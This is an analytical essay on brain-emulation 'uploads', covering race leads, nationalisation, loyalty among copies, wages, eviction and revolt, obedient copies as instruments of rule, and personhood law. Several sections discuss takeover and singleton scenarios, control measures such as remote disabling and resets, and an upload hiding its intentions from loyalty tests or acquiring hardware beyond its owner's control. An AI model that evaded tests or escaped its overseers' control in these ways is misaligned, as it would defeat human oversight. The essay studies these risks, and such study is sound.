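| 1 month | 2-fold | 8-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 2 weeks | 4.5-fold | 90-fold | 67 million-fold |

At one doubling a year, Hanson's twelve-month lead gives a 2-fold advantage, which a rival can cancel by using twice as many chips. At one doubling a month, three months of secrecy gives an 8-fold advantage, but even that might not be enough to dominate. If the leader has 1% of the world's chips and its rivals have the rest, it could run 8 uploads for every 99 of theirs. A twelve-month lead at the same monthly rate would give a 4,096-fold advantage, enough to run about 41 uploads for every one of theirs.

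The table assumes that everyone improves at the same steady rate. In the growth model from the last section, with a returns parameter of 0.5, the advantage from a one-year lead shrinks from 1.5-fold in the first year to 1.17-fold in the fifth. With a returns parameter of 1.2, it grows from 3.8-fold in the first year to 64-fold in the fourth.

If efficiency has a ceiling, the lead eventually disappears. Suppose the cost of running an upload halves every month until it is a thousand times lower, then stops falling. The leader reaches that limit in ten months. A rival a year behind starts its first upload in month 12, cuts the leader's advantage to 8-fold by month 19, and draws level in month 22. Before then, the leader would have to use its advantage to gain something lasting, such as most of the world's chips or a veto over its rivals' research.

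Bostrom also suggested that brain emulation would extend the front-runner's lead, which might let that group develop AI with little interference from others, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*. Uploads would have to come before such AI, and they probably won't. The summary also discusses whether a transition led by uploads would be slow, since they would be faster and more numerous than people but not much cleverer, and describes this as unclear. Speed and numbers could be enough to make a lead valuable, provided that the extra researchers shorten the doubling time.

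### If a government takes over

Shulman doubted that a private firm would keep its lead for long. He expected uploads to soon outnumber people, push wages below what people can live on, and upset the military balance. He thought that any American or Chinese president who understood this would nationalise the firm, and that leaving it in private hands was less likely than letting citizens own nuclear missiles.

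Hanson rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, which he said are good only for war. He said countries would adopt uploads for profit, as one more way of lowering costs. He thought Shulman was imagining a world where everyone expects a total war and therefore fights one.

Shulman's prediction could hold even without total war, because a government might take control of uploads just out of fear of what another government would do with them. Miller expected states to get involved early, spending trillions once cheap uploads were clearly on the way. He worried that the American and Chinese militaries would face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone go slowly and carefully, but each would be better off rushing, whatever the other did.

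If a state seized the firm, the firm would lose its independence, but the project could become stronger. A state can provide chips without persuading lenders or finding customers. It can also use its intelligence services to guard the secret, and merge the leader with its domestic competitors. If uploads needed a thousandth of the chips in the sceptical memo's central estimate, a firm with 1% of the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run 20,000 uploads, and a state that took over 25% could run 500,000. With 25 times the hardware, improvements would arrive up to 25 times sooner.

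Nationalisation could also cause new leaks. Engineers who joined a company may not share the military's aims, and the seizure would show foreign governments that the technology was worth stealing.

A firm that wanted to avoid seizure would have to get its hardware quietly. Shulman suggested selling digital work without revealing its source, or making private deals with people who control large amounts of computing. Both make secrecy harder, because large sales attract attention and partners may talk. Shulman called it absurd to think the firm would be left alone.

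### Do copies stay on the same side?

Hanson said that a leader might take over if it had a powerful cartel, and Shulman thought that copying a template upload was an easy way to build one. Millions of workers would start with the same aims, and regular resets would preserve those aims. Shulman expected the workers to combine cohesion and scale in a way no human organisation has.

Hanson doubted that copies would stay united, asking, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" He also expected profit-seeking projects to scan sane people with valuable skills, who are unlikely to be fanatically loyal. Shulman answered that profit gives an owner a reason to choose people who will stick together, such as the chief executive's family and close friends, because a cartel earns more than competitors do. He thought that copies could settle their differences by something like a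 vote and enforce the result on each other. They would also know that splitting up would bring about the ruthless competition the cartel existed to prevent.

Copies that start with the same aims can still disagree. If a selfish man is copied, each copy will want the man's house for itself, so they will fight over it. A reader commenting on *Shulman On Superorgs*, a later post by Hanson, similarly argues that uploads gain little unity from agreeing to put the individual first. Shulman's cartel needs people who care most about something outside themselves, such as a country or a cause.

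### What identical twins can tell us

Psychologists have tested whether identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, treat each other better than fraternal twins, who share about half. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma game. The identical pairs cooperated more often and more continuously.

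This difference seems to come from the relationship between the twins. The review *Social development of twins* describes an earlier experiment that paired twins aged 8 to 12 with an unfamiliar twin instead of their own, and identical twins then cooperated no more than fraternal twins did.

Other studies find smaller differences or none. *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) reports on 883 twins aged six and a half who did a task for themselves and then for their co-twin. Identical and fraternal twins performed about equally well when working for the co-twin.

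Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, asked 1,443 Spanish twins by telephone how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, that they would sacrifice their life to save their twin. Among same-sex pairs, identical twins averaged 7.91 and fraternal twins 7.44, a gap of about a sixth of the usual spread between people. The two groups did not differ significantly in their stated willingness to fight for their twin. The twins risked nothing by giving these answers, and fraternal twins said they were almost as willing to die for each other, so being identical seems to add only a little to the loyalty between siblings.

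Identical twins are clearly better than other sibling pairs at guessing each other's choices. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, researchers asked children aged 7 to 13 to match their partner's answers without conferring. The 53 identical pairs agreed more than the 85 fraternal pairs or the 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. Copies of an upload should be better at this than any twins, at least soon after copying. They could work together with few instructions, but could also organise a mutiny without sending messages that a guard might intercept.

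The experiments probably understate how alike the copies would be at first. *Twins Reared Together and Apart* (Segal, 2017) reports a typical correlation of about 0.5 between identical twins' personality scores, whether they grew up together or apart. Copies would start with a correlation of 1 and share every memory.

Different experiences could still divide copies of the same person. Segal describes Jack and Oskar, identical twins born in Trinidad in 1933, whose parents separated when they were six months old. Jack was raised Jewish in Trinidad and became strongly pro-British, while Oskar was raised Catholic in Nazi Germany and became strongly pro-German. Their reunion at 20 was cold, and they parted expecting never to meet again. In a later conversation, each realised that in the other's place he would have held the views he loathed. Copies of an adult would have decades of shared history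 to hold them together, but they could also grow apart if a project posted them to different countries and kept them running for years.

Twin studies can't test the hardest cases, such as when copies wake up married to the same person, or when one has to die because another is better at the job. The studies also involve pairs, while a leading project might depend on a million copies. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of betraying the project in a given year, the chance of at least one betrayal would be 63%. The chances wouldn't be independent, because copies that start alike will tend to react alike. That makes copies easier to test than human recruits, since the project can put one in a difficult situation and learn how the rest would behave. But if testers overlook an argument that can persuade one copy to betray the project, it may persuade every copy that hears it.

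### Groups that act as one organism

In his 2010 paper, Shulman considers an extreme case of a united group, the superorganism, which he defines as a group of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Some members might accept deletion because they don't regard it as death, and others because they would die for a cause. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies of her could take up her projects and commitments.

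Even a founder who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to encourage them to care about each other. Suppose she plans to become two copies and cares equally about both. She will do best if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself, so she would want to train them to do so before they drift apart.

A superorganism could protect its inventions without courts. Ordinarily, an improved upload that copied itself freely would drive down its own wages, and pirates would copy it too. Members of a superorganism could agree to limit their numbers to keep profits high, then spend those profits on further experiments to help the leading project stay ahead.

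In Shulman's most alarming example, two powers can each destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who care about their own lives would see a 90% chance of death as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved states and regard the losses as routine. The attacker would need to capture or rebuild enough hardware to run the replacements. Retaliation that killed 90% of its members would probably also destroy many of its data centres and power stations, which take longer to replace.

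In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values are not enough for coordination and that instilling them has drawbacks. Species and human organisations achieve a lot of loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. Evolution has already adapted people to loyal teams, so he suspects that making them more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility. He accepts that many copies of one highly trained worker could coordinate more easily, and that organisations of uploads might be somewhat larger than ours, but he sees no reason for them to grow to include a whole civilisation.

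His best objection concerns innovation. Copies that spend time on different tasks become good at different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned into one mind. A project that keeps returning to a single template would have workers who are decent at every job but worse at each one than a rival's specialists.

This is a serious problem for a project trying to stay both ahead and united, because resets work much better for guards than for researchers. Suppose the project replaces each researcher after a year of experience, and the new copy needs four months to read its predecessor's notes. Researchers would then spend a third of their time catching up, and that share would grow as the notes got longer. Less frequent resets would save time but let the researchers' values drift further, and researchers could do the most damage by defecting because they understand the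 technology best.

Hanson thinks that property rights and contracts would achieve most of the same coordination at lower cost. Before copying, an upload could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and stop running when it can no longer pay for hardware. Shulman had raised a difficulty with this in 2008, arguing that uploads obedient enough to let their whole lineages be deleted would also be obedient enough to help somebody take over the world. But Hanson's contracts need less loyalty than a takeover would. They require a copy to accept only its own death, which others can enforce if necessary, while a takeover also requires copies to work hard for the project's aims for as long as it takes.

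Superorganisms might also end the race by agreement. Shulman suggests that two states that distrust each other could enforce a ban on dangerous research by sending out joint inspection teams of copies loyal to each side. Every inspector could raise the alarm independently. To prevent spying, the teams would send only short, public messages, and the states would regularly reset the inspectors to earlier backups, erasing what they had seen. If enough states joined, Shulman thinks, the arrangement could become a singleton without anyone having won the race. The states would first have to agree on an open-source program to protect the inspectors from tampering, and each would have to be confident that the other's engineers had not found a flaw in it.

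## How could uploads change wages, property and political power?

Uploads could transform an economy without anyone editing their minds. They would only have to be cheap to run and easy to copy.

### Why copying lowers wages

Hanson's 1994 essay explains the mechanism through the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her possessions, job and spouse, while the copy would start from scratch. She has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist, so she considers only whether the copy would find its life worth living. She agrees if its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If they would more than cover it, she agrees even if the copy has to borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

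She can then ask the same question about a second copy, and a third. Every copy adds a lawyer to the market and lowers what clients will pay, but making another makes sense to her until wages fall to her minimum. Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, a few capable lawyers with low minimums would be enough to set the wage for the whole trade, so long as they didn't agree to limit their numbers. The world would then have more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them copies of one woman, and many of the original lawyers would be out of work.

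An upload doesn't need food or housing, so its subsistence wage is mostly the cost of its hardware. If that cost is again $40 an hour, and a human lawyer costs $200, competition between sellers of upload labour would push the hourly price down toward $40, plus the cost of any small comforts the upload insists on. The hardware cost could fall much further. By the figures in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), about $15,000 worth of chips would run a digital worker whose software was as efficient as the brain. If the chips last five years, that is about 34 cents an hour before electricity, which is too little for a person to live on.

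Human wages would fall more slowly while chips were scarce. If the available hardware can run 20,000 lawyers and clients want a million, clients will keep paying close to $200. The uploads won't keep most of that money, because they will bid against each other for hardware to run on, and the difference will go to whoever owns the chips. So uploads earn little more than subsistence whether chips are scarce or plentiful, but human wages fall only as fast as factories can make more chips.

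Humans would keep some jobs longer than others. Early uploads would have crude bodies or none, so Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. People also learn most jobs by working alongside others, which takes time, and a million copies of one person would lack the variety of ideas that creative trades need. But a lack of trained uploads would protect a trade only briefly, because if the pay is good, an investor will lend an upload the money to learn the work.

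Uploads would also compete fiercely with each other. In a 2008 post collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman points out that a template slightly more productive than its rivals can outbid them for hardware, so a small advantage could win most of the market. Whenever a new accounting rule took effect, an investor would train one copy and replace the others with copies of the trained one.

All this assumes that clients want uploads. If they prefer purpose-built AI, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts, human wages could still fall in the same way, but few people would pay to run an upload.

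### Who gets the money?

Cheap labour makes a society richer in total. Clients pay less. According to Shulman, most of the remaining gain goes to investors in scanning, training and hardware, because each can choose among many willing uploads. Biological people would do well if they were among those investors.

In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on a society of uploads (which he calls "ems", short for emulations), Hanson expects people to lose most jobs and live far from the upload cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments. They can afford this because they owned everything from which the upload economy grew. According to his 1994 essay, this requires that people spread their wealth across shares, land and loans to uploads, and that a large enough part of upload wages goes to repaying those loans.

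Diversified savings help only people who have savings. A household that earns $60,000 a year and has $200,000 invested at 3% would need its investments to become ten times as valuable to replace its wages. A household with $20,000 invested would need a hundredfold rise, and one with no investments would gain nothing. Hanson recognized this problem, noting that tax laws encourage families to put most of their wealth into one house and that people who fail to diversify may later demand that politicians fix the mistake. He advised readers to buy mutual funds and look for ways to sell part of their future wages.

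He thought that if politicians had to act, they should tax uploads and copying and compensate people who lose out, since a ban would only move the work to another country. In a footnote, he concedes that if each copy counts as a person, this taxes the poor to benefit the relatively rich. A million copies living at subsistence might have a better case for public money than a comfortable human pensioner. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) take up this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where they consider digital minds with stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has.

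The reading-group post *Superintelligence 18* says people would do quite well if they had some capital, didn't lose too much of it to theft or clever manoeuvring, and didn't multiply too much themselves. It considers these risks fairly small. But people could become much richer and still lose control of the economy. Suppose they start with all the wealth, and each time the economy doubles, uploads get 5% of the return on people's investments and reinvest it at the same rate. After ten doublings, people would own 78% of an economy a thousand times larger, making them about 800 times richer. After 27 doublings, they would own only half. This would take a little over two years if the economy doubled every month, as Hanson assumes, though few economists would accept that assumption.

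Uploads would also be unequal among themselves. Hanson thinks that if scanning is expensive and copying is cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned could fill almost every kind of job before anyone else is uploaded. If politicians delay uploading, computers will keep improving in the meantime, which would give the first uploads a bigger advantage over later ones. He concluded that anyone worried about inequality should want uploads sooner.

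### Would the workers be docile?

The economist Bryan Caplan reviewed *The Age of Em* on Econlib in June 2016. He thought Hanson's future would be either far better or far worse for people than Hanson made it sound, depending on what sort of person gets copied.

Hanson often infers how uploads will behave from how people behave. Caplan objects that owners would copy only a tiny sample of humanity, choosing the people most like robots, humble workaholics with little private life who serve without complaint. If so, most of the detail about upload society in Hanson's book would be wrong. Caplan also argues that people would remain in charge, since the uploads Hanson describes would "dominate" them no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders.

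Hanson had already allowed for part of this in his 1994 essay. He expected investors to look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would work for very little and value life even when it was hard. But he doubted that owners would have such easy control. Replying to a reader beneath Caplan's review, he asked how much control stockholders really have over public companies. He told another reader that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers, which is a reason not to restart a blank copy every morning.

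Caplan is probably right that employers would prefer docile uploads for routine work, where a worker who never objects costs less to manage. Docility is less valuable in someone who has to negotiate, invent or tell the boss that a plan won't work. Employers competing on output per dollar of hardware would choose docile uploads only for jobs where they produced more, which would leave the most powerful jobs to the most independent minds.

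Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether owners would treat uploads cruelly. Hanson says that poor uploads need never feel hunger, pain or exhaustion, and that the rarity of physical punishment in today's advanced workplaces suggests it motivates people badly. Caplan replies that employers don't use pain today because free workers would quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, feared execution, and built the bomb. This is a good reply, but it weakens his own prediction that uploads would be docile workers, since an owner who can copy someone who enjoys the work has little reason to torture anybody.

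In his most serious objection, Caplan assumes that uploads keep ordinary human feelings. Hanson hopes uploads would treat humans as we treat retirees, whose savings we leave alone because seizing them would endanger the legal and financial systems everyone uses, and because we know many retirees personally. Caplan answers that uploads would live through millennia in one human year. He says that if each generation of uploads had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance of a seizure in any human year would be around 40%.

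That figure requires about 100 generations a year, which only very fast uploads could reach. With 25-year generations and a thousandfold speed-up, the chance is 18% a year. At five times human speed, which is about as fast as the first uploads might run, a generation takes five calendar years and the chance is 0.1% a year. Caplan also treats every generation as a fresh risk, but uploads don't have to age or die, and owners could keep starting workers from the same templates.

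In a shorter assessment on Econlib, Caplan adds that fast uploads would soon form a separate identity and social network, while people contributed nothing to an economy they mostly owned. Hanson partly anticipated this in his essay. He observes that short people don't rise up and kill tall people, because the two groups live together and are often close friends, and that violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among people, and warned against banishing them to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. Such friendships would be hard to keep if uploads ran much faster than people, since at a thousandfold speed-up a one-minute chat with a person would last nearly 17 hours for the upload.

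### What happens to an upload that can't pay its rent?

In his 2008 post "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman imagines a Google server farm that houses millions of programmers, all copies of a template called Alice who specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another template, Bob, can do the new work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and Google is about to switch them off.

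If the Alices resist, they have a good chance of winning. They are numerous and skilled, the army may also consist of uploads, and almost every other upload expects the same fate and might join them. Shulman argues that the capacity for violence often depends more on numbers, ability and weapons than on legal title. If the Alices won, the owners would lose their property, and people would lose the investments they were living on.

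If the Alices submit, somebody has found a reliable way to make millions of people accept death. Shulman says that whoever has such a method could also use it to build an obedient force and establish a singleton. Whether or not the Alices submit, he doubts that humans could go on collecting dividends. He quotes Yudkowsky, who found it historically unrealistic that uploads who outnumbered and outthought their owners would remain passive for more than a week of human time.

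In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson replied that submission has been common in history. He said that poor societies have accepted mass slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of unproductive old people, and that the vast majority of these societies were not totalitarian. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he gave the milder example of farmers, who have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their own land.

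His history shows that many people will accept a cruel rule if they have grown up with it. It is weaker evidence about the Alices, because starving farmers are usually scattered and badly armed, while the Alices are healthy experts who live in the same building, run its software and reach the same conclusion at the same moment.

Hanson also listed precautions that lenders could take. They could fit hardware that tracks and disables an upload when its loan falls due, as some lenders do with cars. They could introduce better versions gradually, house copies in different places if they will become obsolete at the same time, and train each family of copies in several trades so that some of them survive. They could choose people who don't revolt even in simulations designed to provoke one. Or they could make other copies of the same person the owners, who would then be the ones to switch the copies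 off.

Shulman agreed that such methods might work, but said his point was that Hanson's scenario required powerful means of control. Hanson answered that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and neither leads to a world dictatorship. Much depends on who can disable the uploads. If each lender can disable only the uploads it has financed, Hanson's comparison with cars is fair. But if one company makes the locking hardware for everybody, or a government can order lenders to use it, a single office could shut down most of the workforce and the army.

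### Ways out of the dilemma

Hanson suggested an alternative to resistance and submission, in which owners might promise every upload a retirement at slow speed. This would be cheap. A retired upload could run for about nine hours a year and spend the rest of the time in storage, which would cost about $350 a year if hardware cost $40 an hour. At 5% interest, a fund of $7,000 would pay for that forever. An upload that earned $42 an hour and paid $40 for hardware could save the money in 3,500 hours of work. The retired upload would experience less than four days every ten years, but it would be alive and might one day find work again.

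Because the promise of retirement adds $2 to the price, a rival that offers its uploads no retirement can charge $40 and take the contract. Hanson himself said that cultures able to avoid such promises without many revolts would have a substantial competitive advantage. Owners would still promise retirement if revolts cost them more than 5% of wages, or if a law required everyone to do so.

Insurance has a similar weakness. The Alices and Bobs could pay into a common fund that retrains or retires whoever loses their market. This works if trades become obsolete at different times, but not if one new template is better at everything, because then all the policyholders claim at once.

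An upload that owns capital doesn't depend on wages. To run at full speed without working, a copy would need about $350,000 a year, the return on $7 million invested at 5%. If a founder split $7 million among a thousand copies, each would get $7,000, enough only to retire at a slow running speed. Shulman accepts that some uploads could own capital, but he expects most to have none, because lenders can choose among many candidates and need not leave them a share.

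Uploads who own little may still need property law. The Bobs have just borrowed money to learn the new language, and if the Alices seize the server farm, the Bobs will have no hardware to run on. So every eviction benefits someone who wants it enforced. How firmly the Bobs support enforcement depends on how long they expect to have work. A Bob who expects twenty more subjective years of work and owns a few shares will side with the owners, while a Bob who expects to be obsolete next month may side with the Alices.

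There are therefore ways out of Shulman's dilemma, but most require uploads to keep more than they need for subsistence, and competition tends to remove that surplus. The owners' precautions also raise a moral problem. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral concern. Choosing people for their willingness to die, testing them in staged revolts and fitting them with a remote switch would reduce the first danger but increase the second.

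### If computing time is easy to steal

Every arrangement so far depends on the owner of a computer controlling what runs on it. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) make the security of that control their main question. They conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if property rights in computing time are essentially enforceable, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

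Someone who steals a factory still needs workers, but someone who breaks into a data centre full of uploads can replace them with copies of their own soldiers or engineers, who can then help steal more machines. Uploads also have reason to fear piracy. In 1994 Hanson imagined millions of illicit copies of one victim being tortured into working in hidden corners, and he expected uploads to want physical skulls that self-destruct when somebody breaks in.

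Eckersley and Sandberg also think that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, when slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson likewise argues that delay makes the change more sudden and unequal. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence, that scanning people before neuroscientists fully understand the brain might be safer too, since more people would then be among the first uploads. They tentatively favour open research over secrecy, though this again depends on the risk of theft. Openness helps if operators can keep the computers secure and may make things worse if they can't.

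### Soldiers and officials who don't refuse

Rulers depend on other people to collect taxes, guard prisons and fire on crowds, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament, but key commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Hanson asked Shulman for a model of how uploads could lead to a world regime, and Shulman pointed to *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The book explains leaders' behavior by the size of the coalition that keeps them in office. Copies of one loyal person could fill most of that coalition's posts, which could shrink it dramatically.

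Copies would help a ruler even if they were no more obedient than anyone else. Suppose an order has to pass through 50 officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 comply is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If they are copies of one person and all react identically, the chance is 90%. The chance for real copies would fall in between, because they would have had different experiences. But the ruler could test the order on one copy first, and use copies of someone else if it refused.

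On the last section's figures, a state might run 500,000 cheap uploads. If they worked day and night, with fresh copies replacing tired ones, they would work as many hours as about 2.2 million full-time staff. They could read messages, audit accounts and direct drones, but they would need robots or willing people to make arrests.

People would keep some leverage while they still ran the power stations and chip factories. Physical force would also give them leverage. *The Age of Em* proposes that uploads might all live in a few giant cities, and Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* observes that a few big bombs could then wipe out all the uploads. A general with missiles and human crews would have a veto over an upload regime until the regime dispersed its computers or replaced the crews.

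In 1994, Hanson saw no clear military implications of uploads apart from cheaper labour and the dangers of any sudden change. He wrote that soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death, but that this is little help in predicting whether attack or defence will be easier. His view is reasonable for a war between two states that both have uploads. Inside one state, whether soldiers will obey matters more than the balance between attack and defence, and copying soldiers directly affects their obedience.

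Shulman asked Hanson how likely a secret government project with a six-month lead would be to turn these methods of control into a singleton. Shulman noted that competition between tribes and states had stopped anyone from holding back more efficient ways of living. The world now has fewer independent governments, and he thought a leading power would be tempted to use its early advantage to prevent free competition between uploads. Hanson wouldn't accept the conclusion without seeing the model behind it, and compared the worry to fears that weaker internet privacy would bring dictatorship to America. Neither had evidence from any society like the one they were describing.

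### What could one upload do alone?

A single upload has no army, so it would have to gain power through money, advice or persuasion. Money is the easiest of these to estimate. An upload that worked day and night at five times human speed and charged $200 an hour would earn about $8.8 million a year. That would make it rich, but thousands of people are richer and don't control governments. It would need an invention, a trading method or a great many copies of itself to earn billions, and copies selling the same service would lower the price of that service.

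An upload could gain further power by advising officials. A minister whose adviser reads everything and answers in seconds may stop checking the answers, and the upload could then influence decisions without holding office. But the minister can ask someone else for a second opinion or dismiss the adviser, and whoever owns the hardware can switch the upload off. The danger grows if rival ministers all consult copies of the same upload, because the second opinion then comes from the same mind.

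An unedited upload faces similar limits when it tries to persuade people. However long it prepares, it is no more charming than the person it was copied from, and it has to win over people who know what it is and may distrust it. A state with half a million ordinary uploads looks more dangerous than one upload with excellent arguments, because the state can act without persuading anyone.

### What self-modification adds

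In the labour market, self-modification would make Alice's problem worse. A useful edit is like a new course of training that owners can apply to every copy at once. If one template became 20% more productive at everything, it could displace uploads in every trade at the same time, and no insurance fund could pay out. Owners could also edit workers to be docile instead of having to find docile ones.

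Editing would also make the eviction dilemma worse. An edit that made uploads indifferent to their own deletion would protect the owners' property, but it would also give a conqueror soldiers who didn't fear death. An upload that controlled its own edits might instead learn to hide its intentions from the tests. A ruler would benefit most from an edit that made loyalty permanent, since that would remove the need for constant resets.

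A single upload would gain the most from self-modification. Without it, the upload would be one fast professional running on hardware that someone else owns. If it made itself much better than any person at investing or persuading, it could buy hardware outside its owner's control and win people's support for leaving it alone. A takeover by one upload depends on improvement that large, and it is uncertain whether an upload could achieve it.

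Hanson expected natural selection among uploads to remove "frills", meaning anything they enjoy that doesn't contribute its share to long-run productivity. Copying alone can select only among people who already exist, all of whom like some frills, but self-modification could produce uploads who like none.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines uploads that stop doing their own arithmetic, then their own writing and planning, because specialised modules from outside suppliers do each job better. Standard modules work more easily with each other than with a human mind, so eventually the most competitive agents consist entirely of modules. These agents might build complex and brilliant things without being conscious. In a second scenario, the minds remain conscious but have no fun. Play, humour and art may have spread among our ancestors partly because they showed off a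 healthy mind, and they would lose that purpose if employers could measure a mind's abilities directly.

Even a small disadvantage in copying could make a trait rare. Suppose 99% of uploads keep a pleasure that earns them nothing, and each therefore ends a round of copying with 10% fewer copies than an upload that has edited it out. Their share of the population would fall to about a third after 50 rounds and about 0.3% after 100.

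Some pleasures would survive because they make uploads more productive. Friendship holds teams together, and a bored mathematician may prove fewer theorems. Uploads and people who live on capital could also keep unproductive pleasures, since they wouldn't have to compete for work, provided that nobody took their property. But Bostrom doesn't think a well-meaning minority would change the outcome while everyone else competes freely. He argues that under some conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of mind prosper, for instance by taxing minds that have removed such pleasures and subsidising the rest. Enforcing that everywhere would probably take a singleton, a single authority with effective control over the world, and loyal copies would be one of the easiest ways to staff it.

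## Could law, custom and physical limits slow or stop them?

Courts might refuse to let an upload own property or sign contracts, though it might get round this by finding a person willing to help. Companies and governments already control the chips, electricity and bank accounts it would need. Customers and managers take time to change what they buy and how they work. Some jobs also depend on physical processes, such as concrete setting, that thinking faster doesn't speed up.

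### Would an upload be a legal person?

Suppose a woman dies when technicians scan her brain. Her house and savings go to her heirs, and the upload that remembers buying the house owns nothing. It can't vote, because voting in national elections generally requires citizenship, which people get by birth or naturalisation. Holding public office usually requires citizenship too. If she survived the scan, she would keep her house and her vote, and the upload would still have neither.

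By default, the upload would be somebody's property, which is the current legal status of machines according to Low, Wan and Wu (2022) in *The Future of Machines*. Courts could in principle treat an upload differently, since legal persons don't have to be human. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, sets out two theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox view, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, which is how corporations, ships and municipalities qualify. On the bundle view, personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties, such as fundamental rights and liability for harm.

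Either theory leaves room for uploads, but no court has yet recognised an AI or a robot as a person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but it never released documents to confirm this. An upload would have a better case than Sophia because it remembers a human life. But according to IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded*, lawyers who consider brain emulation most often look for a body and direct descent from human parents. An upload might have a robot body, but it has no biological parents.

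### Do the new laws against AI personhood cover uploads?

Some American legislators are trying to settle in advance whether AI can be a legal person. Since 2022, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, lawmakers in twelve states have introduced bills denying AI personhood or consciousness, or related bills. Four bills have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. North Dakota's is the mildest because, as Liebman notes, legislators removed the ban on AI personhood and kept only a general definition of "person".

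A 2024 Utah law bars courts, legislative bodies and rule-making agencies in the state from recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, an inanimate object or any of nine other things, including land, weather and plants. The ban covers both the kind of personhood companies have and the kind people have. The text, available in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), defines a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens but doesn't define artificial intelligence.

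An upload's lawyer could argue that a copied human mind isn't artificial in the sense legislators meant. She could also point out that the ban uses the words "human being" only once, in an item covering "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". Taxonomic domains are the broadest groups of living things, and a program doesn't belong to any.

She would probably lose. A judge could easily decide that a thinking program is artificial intelligence, or that the computer running it is an inanimate object. The judge could also consider the bill sponsor's remark to a committee, quoted by Liebman: "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it."

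Tennessee's law of April 2026 is clearer. It excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the summary on FastDemocracy, a site that tracks bills. An upload is a software program, so it would be excluded. According to Legilist's *SB 837*, the original bill also defined a natural person as a living member of Homo sapiens, but the Senate removed that definition. The sponsors were not thinking of uploads. Their concerns included companies that appoint AI chief executives and candidates who try to run chatbots for office, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

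A later legislature can repeal any such law by an ordinary vote, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far when it objects that every one of them closes the question permanently. A court might also strike one down. Jake Davis writes that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, sued over Utah's law in January 2025, arguing that legislators can't constitutionally dictate legal conclusions to judges. The bills have met almost no organised opposition so far, but uploads would have surviving family and friends who vote and could oppose such laws.

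### Working through a human

An upload without rights needs a person to act for it. A sister or a hired lawyer could open a bank account, rent the chips and collect the fees. A company would be more durable, and Utah's and Idaho's laws leave companies' personhood intact. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations operated through AI. Ohio legislators have considered closing this route with a bill, described in Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, that would stop AI from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as a company executive.

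The arrangement depends on trust, because an upload that can't own anything can't sue a sister who empties the account. *Legal Personhood—Contracts (Part 2)* suggests that when a digital mind's legal position is uncertain, a private arbitrator hold the payment until the work is done. That would protect an upload from a customer who doesn't pay, but not from the person who receives the money on its behalf.

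The human intermediary also takes a risk. According to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), since January 2026 people in California who develop, modify or use AI have been unable to defend themselves in court by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If judges applied this to uploads, a sensible intermediary would read everything before signing it, and a fast upload would have to wait while she read and slept. She could avoid the delay by signing without reading, but then nobody would be checking the upload.

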